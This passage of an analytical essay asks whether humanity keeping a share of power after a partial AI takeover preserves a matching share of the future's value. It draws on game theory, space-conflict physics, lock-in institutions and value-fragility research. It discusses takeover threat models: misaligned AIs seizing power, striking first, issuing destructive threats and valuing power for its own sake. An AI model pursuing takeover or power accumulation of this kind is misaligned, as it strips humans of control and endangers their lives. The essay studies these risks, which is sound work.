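Several respondents would reject that simplification. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they said might not make the future bad. Another wouldn't count humanity as disempowered if human preferences, after reflection, still had a major influence on the future. A third took disempowerment to mean that few or none of our values survive, which excludes a future where we deliberately hand over to successors who share many of them. A fourth found the term hard to define, and asked how much control most of us have over our time even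 today.

Under the second of these readings, and probably the third, humanity would not be disempowered if it kept half the power. Someone could therefore give the median answer of 25% and also believe there was a further 25% chance that humanity would permanently lose half its power.

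## Conflict, threats and whether shares of power stay fixed

If humanity has lost half its power, it can lose the rest by growing too slowly, but a rival could also take it, destroy it or threaten to. Taylor's proof that a majority can hold its share assumes a prize of fixed size, so it doesn't cover threats of destruction. In a real conflict the prize can shrink, and some players mind this much more than others.

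### A game the cautious player loses

Wei Dai made up a game to show the problem. At most one of two players, A and B, can win. Each values their own victory at 3 and an outcome where both lose at 0. A values B's victory at 2, but B values A's victory at 0.

Player A moves first and has a button. Pressing it ends the game, with a 60% chance that A wins and a 40% chance that both lose. A can also surrender, which gives B the win, or pass the button to B, who then has the same three options. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

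To solve the game, start with B's decision. Pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B, passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and surrendering is worth nothing, so B will press. A therefore faces these options:

| A's choice | What happens next | Value to A |
|---|---|---|
| Press | A wins with 60% probability | 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 |
| Pass | B presses and wins with 60% probability | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 |
| Surrender | B wins for certain | 2 |

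A surrenders. Nobody presses the button or runs any risk, but B gets the whole prize because B would have pressed.

A had the same button as B and the first turn, but pressing it was worse for A than passing because A could tolerate B's victory. If B had been equally tolerant of A's victory, B would have expected 1.8 from pressing and 2.5 from passing, and so would have passed. A would have passed too, and each would have expected 2.5.

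The result depends on how much A values B's victory. A prefers surrendering to pressing only if B's win is worth more than 1.8 to A, which is 60% of the value of A's own win. If B only wanted to make paperclips, A would press and run a 40% risk of losing everything. So the surrender in Dai's game better models a contest with an AI whose goals humans partly share. In that case, humanity would lose all of its power but only a third of the value it could have had.

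### Threats from people with little to lose

The seventh of Christiano's eleven failure modes is a more direct version of the same problem. Suppose 99% of agents have one set of values and 1% have another. The 1% threaten to destroy the world unless they get an even split. The majority can't usefully make the same threat, because they would lose 99 times as much as the minority if the world were destroyed.

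If the majority refuse, they keep 99% of the future unless the minority carry out the threat, which has probability $p$. Refusing is therefore worth $0.99(1-p)$. Giving in is worth 0.5, because the minority's share rises from 1% to 50%. The majority should give in if $p$ is more than about 49.5%.

Carrying out the threat gains the minority nothing once the majority have refused, so the threat is credible only if the minority have committed to it in advance or don't much care what happens. The majority could commit first to never giving in. But if both sides make unbreakable commitments without knowing about the other's, the world ends. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, lists coercion and destructive conflict as ways that actors with advanced AI could fail to cooperate. Christiano had no strong view on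 how serious the bargaining problem is but could imagine it being a big deal.

Christiano's eighth failure mode is recklessness. Agents that don't care whether the world survives can use profitable but dangerous strategies that more cautious agents avoid. He worries less about this because it seems much easier to cause extinction deliberately than by accident, but he adds that this depends on technology and could change.

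If humanity were the minority, it could also use this kind of threat to protect what it had left, much as the humans in Bales's galaxy case use destructive weapons to keep Earth.

### Racing for the next galaxy

Dai also has a model in which nobody makes threats but competition still shrinks the prize. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each burns some of what it owns to get there, and they divide the new galaxy in proportion to how much each has burned. If A burns $c_A$ and B burns $c_B$, A ends up with

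$$U_A = (0.5 - c_A) + \frac{c_A}{c_A + c_B}.$$

A should keep burning until the last unit gains exactly as much as it costs:

$$\frac{c_B}{(c_A + c_B)^2} = 1.$$

The players are in identical positions, so $c_A = c_B = 0.25$. Each burns half of what it owns, wins half of the second galaxy, and ends with 0.75. If both had burned the same tiny amount, they would have divided the second galaxy the same way and each ended with almost 1.

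Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks long-run resources are mostly a fixed total, doubts that a real race would waste nearly this much. His best guess is that a party could send an enormous number of probes at close to the maximum possible speed using a very small fraction of its resources, so burning more of them wouldn't help. He says he hasn't looked into this seriously and could be totally wrong.

Dai replied that the energy needed to accelerate a probe grows without limit as the probe approaches the speed of light, and that the probe also needs fuel to slow down. The figures below, for a trip to the Andromeda galaxy 2.5 million light years away, partly support each side.

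| Speed, as a fraction of light speed | Kinetic energy, in multiples of the probe's rest-mass energy | Arrival after a beam of light |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 6 | 25,000 years |
| 99.9% | 21 | 2,500 years |
| 99.99% | 70 | 250 years |

Another participant argued that getting closer to the speed of light soon stops being worth the extra energy. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% of light speed more than triples the energy needed and saves about 2,250 years on a journey of 2.5 million years. But 2,250 years is plenty of time for the first arrivals to claim everything. Dai accepted that extra speed eventually stops helping, but thought a party could still gain by sending more ships, including warships.

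The share of resources wasted also depends on the size of the prize. If Dai's players were racing for $V$ galaxies instead of one, each would want to burn $V/4$ galaxies. Once $V$ reached 2, they would burn the entire galaxy they owned between them. That is a third of the total if the prize is two galaxies, but only 0.1% if it is a thousand. So a single all-out race from a small home region to the rest of the universe would waste very little of the total.

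But if ships can reach only the next galaxy, the colonists have to race again from there. If they treat each race like the first, they burn half of every galaxy except the last. Dai raised this possibility by asking whether ships could cross the universe in one trip, but the discussion ended without settling the question.

Even in the worst version of this race, both players keep equal shares, so a humanity that began with half the power would still have half, though of a smaller total.

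### Rivals that only want to expand

Two players who trusted each other could avoid nearly all the waste in Dai's race. In a July 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, Carlsmith distinguishes contests like this one, which leave everyone worse off than some available agreement would, from contests in which certain values have a built-in advantage. He is fairly optimistic about the first kind because everyone has a reason to want the agreement, but he worries more about the second.

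His main example is an agent with "locust-like" values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. It might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. A paperclip maximiser would not want to waste so many potential paperclips, so people could offer it a deal in which both sides slow down. A locust-like agent would refuse the deal because it wants to burn the galaxy.

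Making one player in Dai's model a locust gives some idea of the difference. If B is the locust, it burns its whole half of the first galaxy. A's best reply is to burn about 0.21 of a galaxy, which wins it only 29% of the second galaxy. If both continue in the same way, A gets 16% of the third and 8% of the fourth. A keeps about 0.62 of a galaxy in total, however many galaxies there are to settle. This assumes that A thinks about only one race at a time and that the locust can't take what A has kept. A more far-sighted A would burn more in the early races, but that would mean behaving more like a locust.

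Dai's button game doesn't fit neatly into either of Carlsmith's categories. The players waste nothing, and no other outcome would be better for both, yet the cautious player ends up with no power. Dai made this point when Greenblatt suggested that negotiation over space should be easy. An agreement that preserves the total can still change how it is divided.

Carlsmith admits that locusts are a slightly unfair example, since he can pick the most troublesome of all possible values and real competition might never produce them. But there are milder versions of the problem. An agent that comes to value power for its own sake may gain a small advantage over one that wants power for something else, and competition would then select for the change. Decent agents may be at a disadvantage if they refuse to lie, steal or use strategies that involve a lot of suffering. Agents that never stop to reflect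 may be quicker. Some people point out that liberal societies have competed well so far. Carlsmith answers that a hundred years is a small sample of the possible political strategies.

The obvious remedy is to stop anyone from creating such agents, or at least stop the agents from growing. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require a good deal of this, but finds it frightening. It would take a lot of control over what people may build and where they may settle, and the people exercising that control might be worse than the competition they were preventing.

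### Whether territory in space can be defended

If humanity could keep what it already had, it could tolerate a faster or greedier neighbour. In a comment on Carlsmith's talk, Greenblatt gave perhaps an 80% chance that defenders would mostly have the advantage in space conflict. He concluded that letting locusts compete freely would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation.

The second figure follows from the first if locusts take everything when attack is easier and nothing when defence is easier. If they took only half when attack was easier, the expected loss would be 10%. The expected loss is an average in both cases, and Greenblatt's 20% describes a one-in-five chance of losing nearly everything.

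He reasons that things in space are far apart and take a lot of resources to reach quickly. Whoever gets to a star first can protect it with a small fraction of its resources, while an attacker has to send far more across that distance. Carlsmith is less sure, and says in the talk that people often tell him they are confident about this.

Beren Millidge works through the physics in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025), though he warns that he isn't a physicist. He imagines a war between a civilisation in the Milky Way and one in Andromeda, each able to use the energy of its whole galaxy, and considers three weapons.

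The most powerful weapon is a laser. A civilisation that combined the output of many stars could focus around $10^{35}$ watts on a spot a few hundred kilometres across, enough to blow the Earth apart in about a millisecond. The target would get no warning. But attackers in Andromeda see the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and their beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. They could predict where a star will be by then, but not the position of a space habitat that changes course at random.

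Projectiles travelling at 90% of the speed of light can steer towards moving targets as they approach, but defenders who spot the launch have more than 250,000 years of warning. The defenders can make a projectile miss with a small push from a laser instead of destroying it, and a miss is harmless because space is mostly empty.

An invasion fleet is the least promising weapon because it has to slow down. Braking could take thousands of years and would be visible across the target galaxy, and the fleet would arrive to face an enemy with all its industry nearby. Millidge concludes that the attackers would probably use more resources on the war than they could gain from it. He makes exceptions for attackers who hate the defenders on principle and for young civilisations that haven't prepared.

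The conclusion depends on how far apart the powers are. If two powers divided a single galaxy and lived in neighbouring systems four light years apart, their targeting information would be only eight years out of date, and if they shared a planet it would be current.

Staying safe also reduces output. In Millidge's scenario, defenders survive by spreading out into billions of moving habitats, which are less efficient than large structures around stars. Greenblatt calls this a major counterargument to his own view, since the most efficient structures may be too slow to dodge attacks. If humanity had to give up 30% of its output to stay safe, its half of the resources would produce only as much as 35% of the resources would in peacetime.

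Greenblatt also puts the chance that someone could trigger vacuum decay at around 40%. Another commenter asked how this fitted with defence dominance, since no border would stop a process that destroys everything it reaches. Greenblatt replied that defence dominance meant people could easily defend resources against someone who wanted them, and vacuum decay gives nobody any resources. That definition is sensible, but a weapon that destroys everything and captures nothing is what Christiano's 1% would need for their threat. If defence dominance and the possibility of triggering vacuum decay are independent, there is only a 48% chance that space is both hard to conquer and free of this threat.

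### Institutions that could hold shares fixed

If borders were easy to defend, shares of power would stay fixed without anybody agreeing to it. People might also fix them deliberately. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, explains how AI could make this possible.

An institution meant to last for millions of years has to preserve its purpose. Written laws don't cover every new case, but the institution could store whole AI minds that understand its purpose and ask them. It could guard against copying errors by keeping several copies and going with the majority. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of being wrong about something, a majority of three is wrong about 0.03% of the time and a majority of five about 0.001%.

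The AI systems running the institution might also change their values as they learn. To guard against this, the institution could bring hard cases to a fresh copy of the original system, which hasn't had the experiences that might have changed the others. It could also regularly test its working systems and reset those that don't need long memories. The authors are less certain about preventing these changes than about storing information, because they can't rule out every source of drift.

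Finally, the institution has to survive its enemies. It would watch for anyone building weapons of mass destruction or a rival institution, and stop groups from leaving to settle space outside its control. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, unless it meets aliens.

This last step assumes an institution that starts out with uncontested economic and military dominance. Humanity wouldn't have that if it held half the power and an unaligned AI held the other half, so the two sides would have to build the institution together. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that parties with different values could design AI systems to represent a compromise between them, and give those systems the power to enforce it. Each side would need to check that the enforcer was neutral. Humanity might not be good at this, since it would have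 just lost half its power by misjudging an AI system.

Shares of power could also become fixed without any institution. If independent groups sent settlers in different directions, they might soon be too far apart to ever coordinate again.

Until shares of power are fixed, they may become more unequal even between two sides with identical abilities. A comment on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* describes an argument that if growth is faster than exponential, an actor that starts with more than half of all resources and doesn't trade will keep increasing its share. Suppose each side's growth rate is proportional to its size, and they start with 60 and 40 units. By the time the larger side has 600, the smaller has only 100, and its share has fallen from 40% to 14%. Copying the larger side's methods doesn't help the smaller side, because the larger side's only advantage is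 its size.

An exactly equal split would stay equal under this kind of growth, but any small lead would widen. Humanity would therefore pull further ahead if it had lost 10% of its power, but fall further behind if it had lost 55%.

### Attack and defence on Earth

Humanity has to get through the period before it settles space, when nobody has millions of light years of distance to protect them. One critic of the strategy-stealing assumption compares it to a duel in which a slow cowboy plans to copy a fast one. The slow cowboy correctly concludes that he should shoot first, but he has already been shot. The critic thinks attack is currently so much easier than defence that a hostile group with even 0.25% of the world's resources would have a high chance of winning everything.

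A defender of the assumption replied that it requires only that an equally good strategy exist, not that anyone wait and copy the other side's moves. In this case, humanity could disable the hostile group first. The critic answered that humanity would need to know about the group, which has good reason to hide until it is ready.

Suppose there are 99 human groups and one AI, all equally strong, and whoever strikes first destroys the rest and takes everything. If all hundred are equally willing to strike, a human group wins 99 times out of 100, so humanity's expected share is 99%, consistent with Taylor's theorem. But the winning group would have wiped out the other 98 human groups. Humanity keeps its expected share only if the human groups are as willing to strike as the AI, which almost nobody would want, and if they hold back, the AI wins.

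Other commenters doubt that attack has such a large advantage. One thinks biology is the field that most favors attack and is much less convinced that attack has the advantage elsewhere. He also points out that AI would let defenders expand their resources as fast as attackers could. One reply is that the two sides may not be equally willing to expand. A hostile group could devote everything it controlled to military production, while more responsible people would hesitate to do that to the Moon, let alone the Earth.

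Past wars between humans may not tell us much about a conflict with AI systems, because the winners usually hoped to live in the territory afterwards. People already have weapons that could make the planet unfit for civilisation, and the main defence so far has been to persuade everyone not to use them. That defence is weaker against an AI system that doesn't need clean air or crops. For some technologies, the only reliable protection may be to stop anyone from trying to use them, which would require the kind of surveillance and control that worries Carlsmith.

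If the critic is right, an AI with 1% of the power would be nearly as dangerous as one with half, and a partial loss of power would usually become total before long. If power were split evenly, humanity would be just as dangerous to the AI, so each side would have a reason to strike first.

### What would settle the disagreement

The most urgent question is whether defenders on Earth can detect and stop a small, well-hidden group before it acts. Some of the evidence will come from ordinary security work, as people learn whether better AI does more to prevent attacks or to enable them. A clear advantage for defenders would make it much more plausible that humanity could keep a half share until it reached space. If attackers had the advantage, a division of power would probably need an enforcer that both sides trusted, so it would be important to know whether people can verify an AI system's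 goals well enough to give it that job.

In the race to settle space, the key number is the fraction of its resources that a party must use to claim its share of the reachable galaxies. Engineers could estimate this from the size of the smallest probe that can start a colony, the energy needed to launch and stop it, and how far it can travel without refuelling. If the fraction is tiny, Greenblatt is right that the total is nearly fixed. If settlers have to stop and refuel in every galaxy, Dai's race is a better model, and locusts are a much more serious problem.

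After settlement, whether shares of power stay fixed depends heavily on whether the most efficient structures can survive an attack and whether vacuum decay is possible. Physicists may be able to resolve the question of vacuum decay long before anyone could try to trigger one. If they ruled it out, Christiano's 1% would need some other way to threaten everyone, and a humanity with half the galaxies would have one less reason to give any of them up.

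## How much value a share of power can produce

Suppose humanity permanently keeps half the power, and nobody ever threatens its half. Xu says humanity will then achieve half of the future's potential value. That follows if value is proportional to resources, but value could grow more slowly or more quickly. The functions in this table are only illustrations. In each, $x$ is humanity's share, and the other side's share produces no value.

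| Humanity's share | Linear: $x$ | Saturating: $1-e^{-10x}$ | Squared: $x^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99% | 25% |
| 10% | 10% | 63% | 1% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 0.01% |

Losing half the power costs half the value in the first case, almost nothing in the second and three quarters in the third.

The linear function fits the view that each parcel of resources adds value independently of the others. If a happy town is worth creating here, a second one in another galaxy is worth just as much. According to Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, we could only ever affect about 20 billion galaxies, so on this view an ideal society filling only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future.

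Forethought considers it very implausible that value grows faster than resources. If value grew with the square of resources, two equally good civilisations that each had half the universe and never met would each be worth a quarter of the maximum. Dividing the universe between them would then halve its value, which seems wrong. Some projects need a minimum size, but half the reachable universe is big enough for almost any of them.

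The saturating function is harder to dismiss.

### If value has an upper limit

*Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live wonderfully happy and free lives, with almost no suffering even among animals. Most people would say that this achieves much of the value any future could. MacAskill and Assadi report an intuition against trading a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of a better future, however good, and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. But common-sense utopia fits around a single star, so someone with a linear view should take the gamble.

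One way to respect the intuition is to put a ceiling on value. If $w_i$ is the wellbeing of person $i$, the value of an outcome is

$$V = f\left(\sum_i w_i\right),$$

where $f$ always rises but never passes some limit. If the limit is low enough, humanity could lose half the universe, or nearly all of it, and still get close to the maximum.

MacAskill and Assadi raise several problems with the ceiling. It has to be low enough that most futures get near it, but high enough that we aren't near it already, since otherwise there would be little reason to care so much about the long-run future. And if it applies to the whole universe, our best action today depends on how happy people were in ancient societies and how well distant aliens are doing, which seems absurd.

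A ceiling on the value of the whole universe may also make no practical difference. Suppose there are a million civilisations with resources like ours and the saturating function applies to their combined total. Humanity can then move the total only a tiny distance along the curve, and a smooth curve is almost straight over such a distance. Half of humanity's resources would add 50.0001% of the value that all of its resources would add. For a half share to be worth 99% of a full share, the ceiling must apply to the difference humanity makes, regardless of what exists elsewhere.

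The most serious problem is that badness doesn't seem to have a limit. Suppose somebody used all the resources of the solar system to keep a huge number of beings in excruciating pain for very long lives. MacAskill and Assadi think it at least fairly plausible that a hell with ten times as many beings would be ten times as bad, even though a utopia ten times as big may not seem ten times as good. It seems that you could always make a hell twice as bad by making it bigger.

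There are about $10^{22}$ star systems within reach. If badness has no limit, but goodness has a limit so low that a utopia around one star already comes close to it, then the worst possible future is more than $10^{22}$ times as bad as the best one is good. Anyone who gives that worst future a probability above one in $10^{22}$ should then think that humanity's survival is bad in expectation.

Much also depends on whether we subtract the bad from the good before or after applying the ceiling. Suppose humanity keeps 90% of resources and does good with them, the other 10% is used to do equally intense harm, and we apply the saturating function to both.

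- Subtracting first leaves a net 80% of resources doing good, which is worth 99.97% of the maximum.
- Applying the function separately gives 99.99% for the good and −63% for the bad, a total of about 37%.

Forethought finds it more natural to value the good and bad parts of a future separately, then subtract. If you subtract first, a future with a million galaxies of misery and just enough happy galaxies to cancel them is worth nothing, but adding one common-sense utopia around one star makes it mostly great. The separate method avoids this, but it means that even a small amount of suffering can greatly reduce a future's value. If one star's worth of utopia gets halfway to the maximum value, one star's worth of equally intense misery gets halfway to an equally distant minimum. A civilisation across $10^{22}$ stars would then miss out on a mostly great future if one of those stars held that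 much misery.

An upper limit on value therefore helps Xu only in some cases. Losing half the universe to a paperclip maximiser might barely reduce total value, but losing a single star system to a torturer might halve it.

### If the best uses are a thousand times better

Another challenge to the linear function is that how people use resources may matter far more than how many they have. MacAskill and Assadi use "valorium" to mean whatever produces the most value per unit of resources. If pleasure is all that matters, valorium might be the kind of computer that generates the most pleasure per joule. They consider the claim that the best uses of resources are, on average, more than a thousand times as good as the other positive uses that future civilisations are likely to choose.

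An argument for this claim should consider the arrangements of matter that people are likely to make, rather than all possible arrangements. Nearly all possible arrangements are worthless, but nearly all of them also fail to be a working car, and General Motors still makes cars.

The evidence is mixed. In one preliminary survey, over half of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, although Forethought suspects that he was exaggerating. On the other hand, perceived brightness, loudness and weight rise only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and some evidence suggests that pleasant feelings do the same.

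MacAskill and Assadi also suggest imagining a choice between ten years as good as the best moments of your life, and three days of the best possible experience followed by neutral existence for the rest of the ten years. Ten years is about 1,200 times as long as three days, so if you would choose the ten years, you presumably don't think the best possible experience is more than 1,200 times as good as your own best moments. But this may just be a failure of imagination, and they remain agnostic about the claim.

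If the claim is true, it might seem that a future either consists of valorium or is worth almost nothing, which would support the all-or-nothing picture (Dichotomy). But this doesn't follow, because different groups can own different parts of the universe. Suppose a fraction $q$ of resources goes to valorium and the rest goes to things a thousandth as good. As a fraction of the maximum, the total is

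$$V = q + \frac{1-q}{1000}.$$

The total is 50.05% if half the universe makes valorium, and 10.09% if a tenth does. It can fall anywhere between the extremes even if there is nothing of middling quality to make.

However, the claim undermines Xu's argument in another way. If humanity starts with everything, but only a tenth of its resources belong to people who would make valorium, the future is worth 10.09% of the maximum.

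- If humanity loses half its resources and the whole loss falls on the other owners, the future is still worth 10.04%. Humanity has lost half its power and about 0.5% of the value.
- If humanity loses only a tenth of its resources, but it is the tenth that would have made valorium, the future is worth 0.09%. Humanity has lost a tenth of its power and 99% of the value.

On this view, losing half the power means losing half the value only if the loss falls evenly on people who would use their resources well and people who wouldn't. If an AI system took power mainly from careless owners, the share of value lost would be much smaller than the share of power lost. It would be much larger if the people who cared most about the long-run future were also the most willing to hand their resources to a promising AI system.

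Trade could make a share of power worth more than its size. In an example from Forethought, most people want something like a common-sense utopia, while a minority wants as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy, and both would get a future close to the best by their own standards. A small group might achieve this by buying what others don't much want, just as a collector can acquire most of the surviving Roman coins of one type without being the richest person in the world.

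Trade works worst between groups that always want more of everything. They might still find something that satisfies both. For example, a group that values bliss and a group that values wisdom could create beings with plenty of each. But if each group has its own specific idea of the best use of matter, neither gains much by compromising. People who want to fill the universe with happiness would probably get little from trading with a paperclip maximiser, but people who mainly want to keep the Earth might do well, since the maximiser has no special attachment to it.

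### Who holds the lost share

In the calculations so far, the lost share of power produces little or no value. The table below applies the earlier formula, $s + (1-s)v$, to several values of $v$, the value that each unit of power produces when others hold it. These values are again illustrative.

| Who holds the lost share | $v$ | Value after losing 50% | Value after losing 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
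| People or AIs who use it as well as we would | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| AIs with partly good aims | 0.4 | 70% | 94% |
| Indifferent AIs | 0 | 50% | 90% |
| Agents whose harm is as intense as our good | −1 | 0% | 80% |
| Agents whose harm is nine times as intense | −9 | −400% | 0% |

If other people hold the lost share, humanity hasn't lost any power, though a particular country or family may have. Whether the first row describes that country or family depends on how similar people's considered values are. Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, says he wouldn't be surprised if the futures that various other humans would choose after reflection were pretty great by his own standards.

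An indifferent AI makes paperclips, or anything else that is neither good nor bad. People who care mainly about preventing suffering may lose nothing if half the universe goes to paperclips. Carlsmith notes that they are comparatively fine with paperclips, staples or rocks. They might even prefer the paperclips if some suffering is likely wherever humans settle.

The last two rows are the worrying ones. Losing half the power leaves a future worth nothing if the lost half does as much harm per unit as the kept half does good. After a 10% loss, the harm per unit has to be nine times the good per unit, and after a 1% loss, 99 times.

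A factor of nine may not be far-fetched for beings like us. MacAskill and Assadi point out that it's much easier to cause a person terrible pain than rapturous joy. They explain this by evolution. An animal can lose all its chances to have offspring in the few minutes it takes to be killed, but nothing that happens in a few minutes can improve them as much. Beings with a different history might be capable of joys as great as our worst pains.

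An agent would also need a reason to cause all this harm. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt considers whether training could give an AI a strange preference about humans, because humans are so prominent in the training data. He thinks this is unlikely, because an AI that reflected on its preferences would probably settle on something less specific. If it did happen, he expects the results to be much less bad than a universe designed for suffering.

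Harm could also come from threats or carelessness. Forethought warns that using even a small fraction of resources to carry out threats could cancel most of the value of the future if bad things weigh more heavily than good ones. The same paper mentions people who create digital servants with bad lives because the servants are useful. Like farmers today, these people don't want suffering for its own sake. Humans could easily do this in their own half, so the share of power they keep may also produce less than one unit of value per unit of power.

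### Half the resources or half the goals

A future in which humanity keeps half the resources is very different from one in which a single AI system has all the resources and goals that are half right, because only the first leaves someone with all of our values in control of half the universe.

In *Value is Fragile*, Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the best-known examples of what could happen if a mind lacked just one human value. A mind with nearly all human values except our dislike of repetition might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. A mind that shares all our values except our concern for conscious experience might fill the galaxy with genuine discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy, although Yudkowsky isn't sure such a mind is possible. He claims that some single omissions would be enough to make the future worthless, but not that all of them would.

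Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a version of this idea in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, which compete for limited resources, but gives a robot a goal that mentions only some of them. If the world settles into a final state, the robot will have reduced every attribute missing from its goal to the lowest possible level. If a missing attribute were above that level, the robot could reduce it further to get more of an attribute in its goal.

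Their example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. Value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to no more than 100. The designers leave out diversity and wellbeing, which are harder to measure.

We can use the same numbers to compare half the goals with half the resources. We assume that no attribute can fall below zero, and that halving the resources lowers the limit from 100 to 50. The last column multiplies the four attributes instead of adding them.

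| | Value if attributes add | Value if attributes multiply |
|---|---|---|
| All four goals, all the resources | 20 | 625 |
| Two of the four goals, all the resources | 14.1 | 0 |
| All four goals, half the resources | 14.1 | 156 |

If value is the sum of the attributes, losing half the goals reduces value as much as losing half the resources. Either loss leaves 71% of the value rather than 50%, because each attribute takes more resources to raise the higher it already is. If value is the product of the attributes, half the resources still produce a quarter of the value, but half the goals produce none.

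So Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on how the parts of a good life combine. Adding their values seems too generous in his examples, since a universe full of discoveries but without conscious beings doesn't seem worth most of what we wanted. Forethought instead multiplies the factors in a toy model of the future's value. If there are five independent factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average factor is 0.5 but the average product is only about 0.03. Small errors also compound. An AI that got 90% on each of five factors would achieve 59% of the value, but with twenty factors only 12%.

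Partly correct goals can also do worse than nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under fairly general conditions, the final result can be arbitrarily bad if the attributes missing from the goal can fall far enough. A community's wellbeing, for example, can fall below zero.

Including every attribute isn't enough to prevent this, because the AI might trade them off against each other in the wrong way. *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?*, a post by members of Dovetail Research, gives the example of an AI that runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but might still serve as many terrible meals as possible. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), the paper behind the post, proves that such goals can exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. Estimating how likely they are requires an assumption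 about which goals are more probable. According to the post, even if we make the natural assumption that simpler goals are more probable, different ways of measuring simplicity can make the probability of catastrophe as high or as low as you like.

An AI could also go wrong by valuing a means to a good end for its own sake. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can reach a valuable goal, but it must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If its training also gives it a small reward for being in a state on the way to the goal, it gets more reward on average by staying there forever. Power is the most obvious such means. An AI with otherwise excellent values and a slight fondness for power might keep gathering influence and never use it. The same could happen to people, so humanity might hold half the power indefinitely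 and produce much less than half the value.

Carlsmith is more cautious. He thinks the image of a paperclip maximiser makes fragility look more certain than it is. An AI with slightly strange ideas of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty might behave much like one with the right ideas, at least until it pushed those ideas to extremes, and it's unclear how extreme they would have to be. He also thinks fragility can fail quite easily if an AI has wants that are easy to satisfy and at least some concern for what others want.

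Dividing power among many AI systems isn't enough either. Carlsmith imagines that one fills its part of the universe with paperclips, another with staples and another with thumbtacks. If all of these are worthless to you, the variety doesn't help. Dividing the universe protects your values only if somebody who shares them gets a part of it. The strongest point in favour of Xu's half may be that humanity doesn't have to specify its values correctly to act on them.

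### A trillionth of the universe

If humanity's share fell to a trillionth, humanity would still have about ten billion of the $10^{22}$ reachable star systems, more than one for everyone now alive. On the linear view, this is practically the same as losing everything.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that something like this is a likely result of building superintelligence soon. In this scenario, the AIs keep nearly everything but care slightly about humans and give them a small allocation. Life within it could be excellent, because superintelligent AIs would have no use for humans and no reason to exploit them as we exploit farm animals. People would be limited only by how much matter they had. They could never grow into minds as large as the AIs in charge, and their resources would run out sooner after the stars had burned out.

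People disagree about whether AIs would leave us even that much. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt argues that keeping humans physically alive would probably delay the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month, which he thinks would reduce their long-run resources by well under a billionth. Scanning everyone's brain and keeping only the digital copies might reduce them by about a trillionth. An AI might accept this loss because it cares a little about us, or because aliens or others who care would compensate it.

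A commenter on the post replies that caring slightly about something doesn't normally lead to giving it a small share of resources. If you value peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents, you buy peaches rather than filling 1% of your pantry with apples. A billionth of the universe is still several galaxies, and an AI that slightly likes humans may much prefer what else it could do with those galaxies.

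The disagreement is partly about the shape of the AI's preferences. Suppose the AI gives humans a fraction $h$ of its resources and keeps the rest, and let $c$ be the weight it puts on humans. If its preferences are linear,

$$U = (1-c)(1-h) + ch,$$

it gives humans nothing whenever $c$ is less than a half. If they are logarithmic,

$$U = (1-c)\ln(1-h) + c\ln h,$$

the best choice is $h = c$, so an AI that puts a billionth of its weight on humans gives them exactly a billionth.

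Greenblatt answers that he isn't assuming diminishing returns. By slight caring he means a willingness to spend a tiny fraction of your resources on something however rich you are. He thinks people often care in this way, and that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. Another commenter thinks it absurd to expect this from a superintelligence, since a mind that ignored the difference between one galaxy and a billion would be bad at a lot of other things. Greenblatt's definition answers the objection about peaches, but the disagreement is then about how likely AIs are to care in that way.

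People cite human behaviour as evidence for both sides. A comment on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* repeats an analogy from Yudkowsky. If AIs surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap big enough to light the Earth would take about as small a share of their resources as a few dollars is of a billionaire's wealth, yet billionaires don't give you a few dollars. The reply is that a billionaire can't afford to help everyone with a similar claim, whereas there is only one humanity and saving it would take little of what the AIs have. People do spend something on endangered species, though many species have gone extinct anyway.

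Greenblatt originally guessed that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of the people alive would die, with about a 25% chance of human extinction. Some of those deaths would happen during the takeover, when killing people might be useful. In later comments he was somewhat less optimistic, giving only about a 35% chance that AIs would care enough about keeping humans alive for its own sake to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on it. He still thought trade might give them a reason to. Another participant thought no one should put the chance of AIs being nice enough above 25%.

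These estimates all assume that the AIs have effectively all the power. If humanity had half, and could defend it, people wouldn't have to depend on anyone else caring about them. The difference between a half share and a trillionth share is easy to miss if we only ask whether humans survive.

The value of a one-trillionth share also depends on how many resources it takes for value to level off. Under the saturating function in the first table, the share is worth about a hundred-billionth of the maximum. For it to be worth half the maximum, value would have to level off with about 70 billion times fewer resources. The view that common-sense utopia is nearly the best possible future implies that value levels off even earlier, since such a utopia needs only one star.

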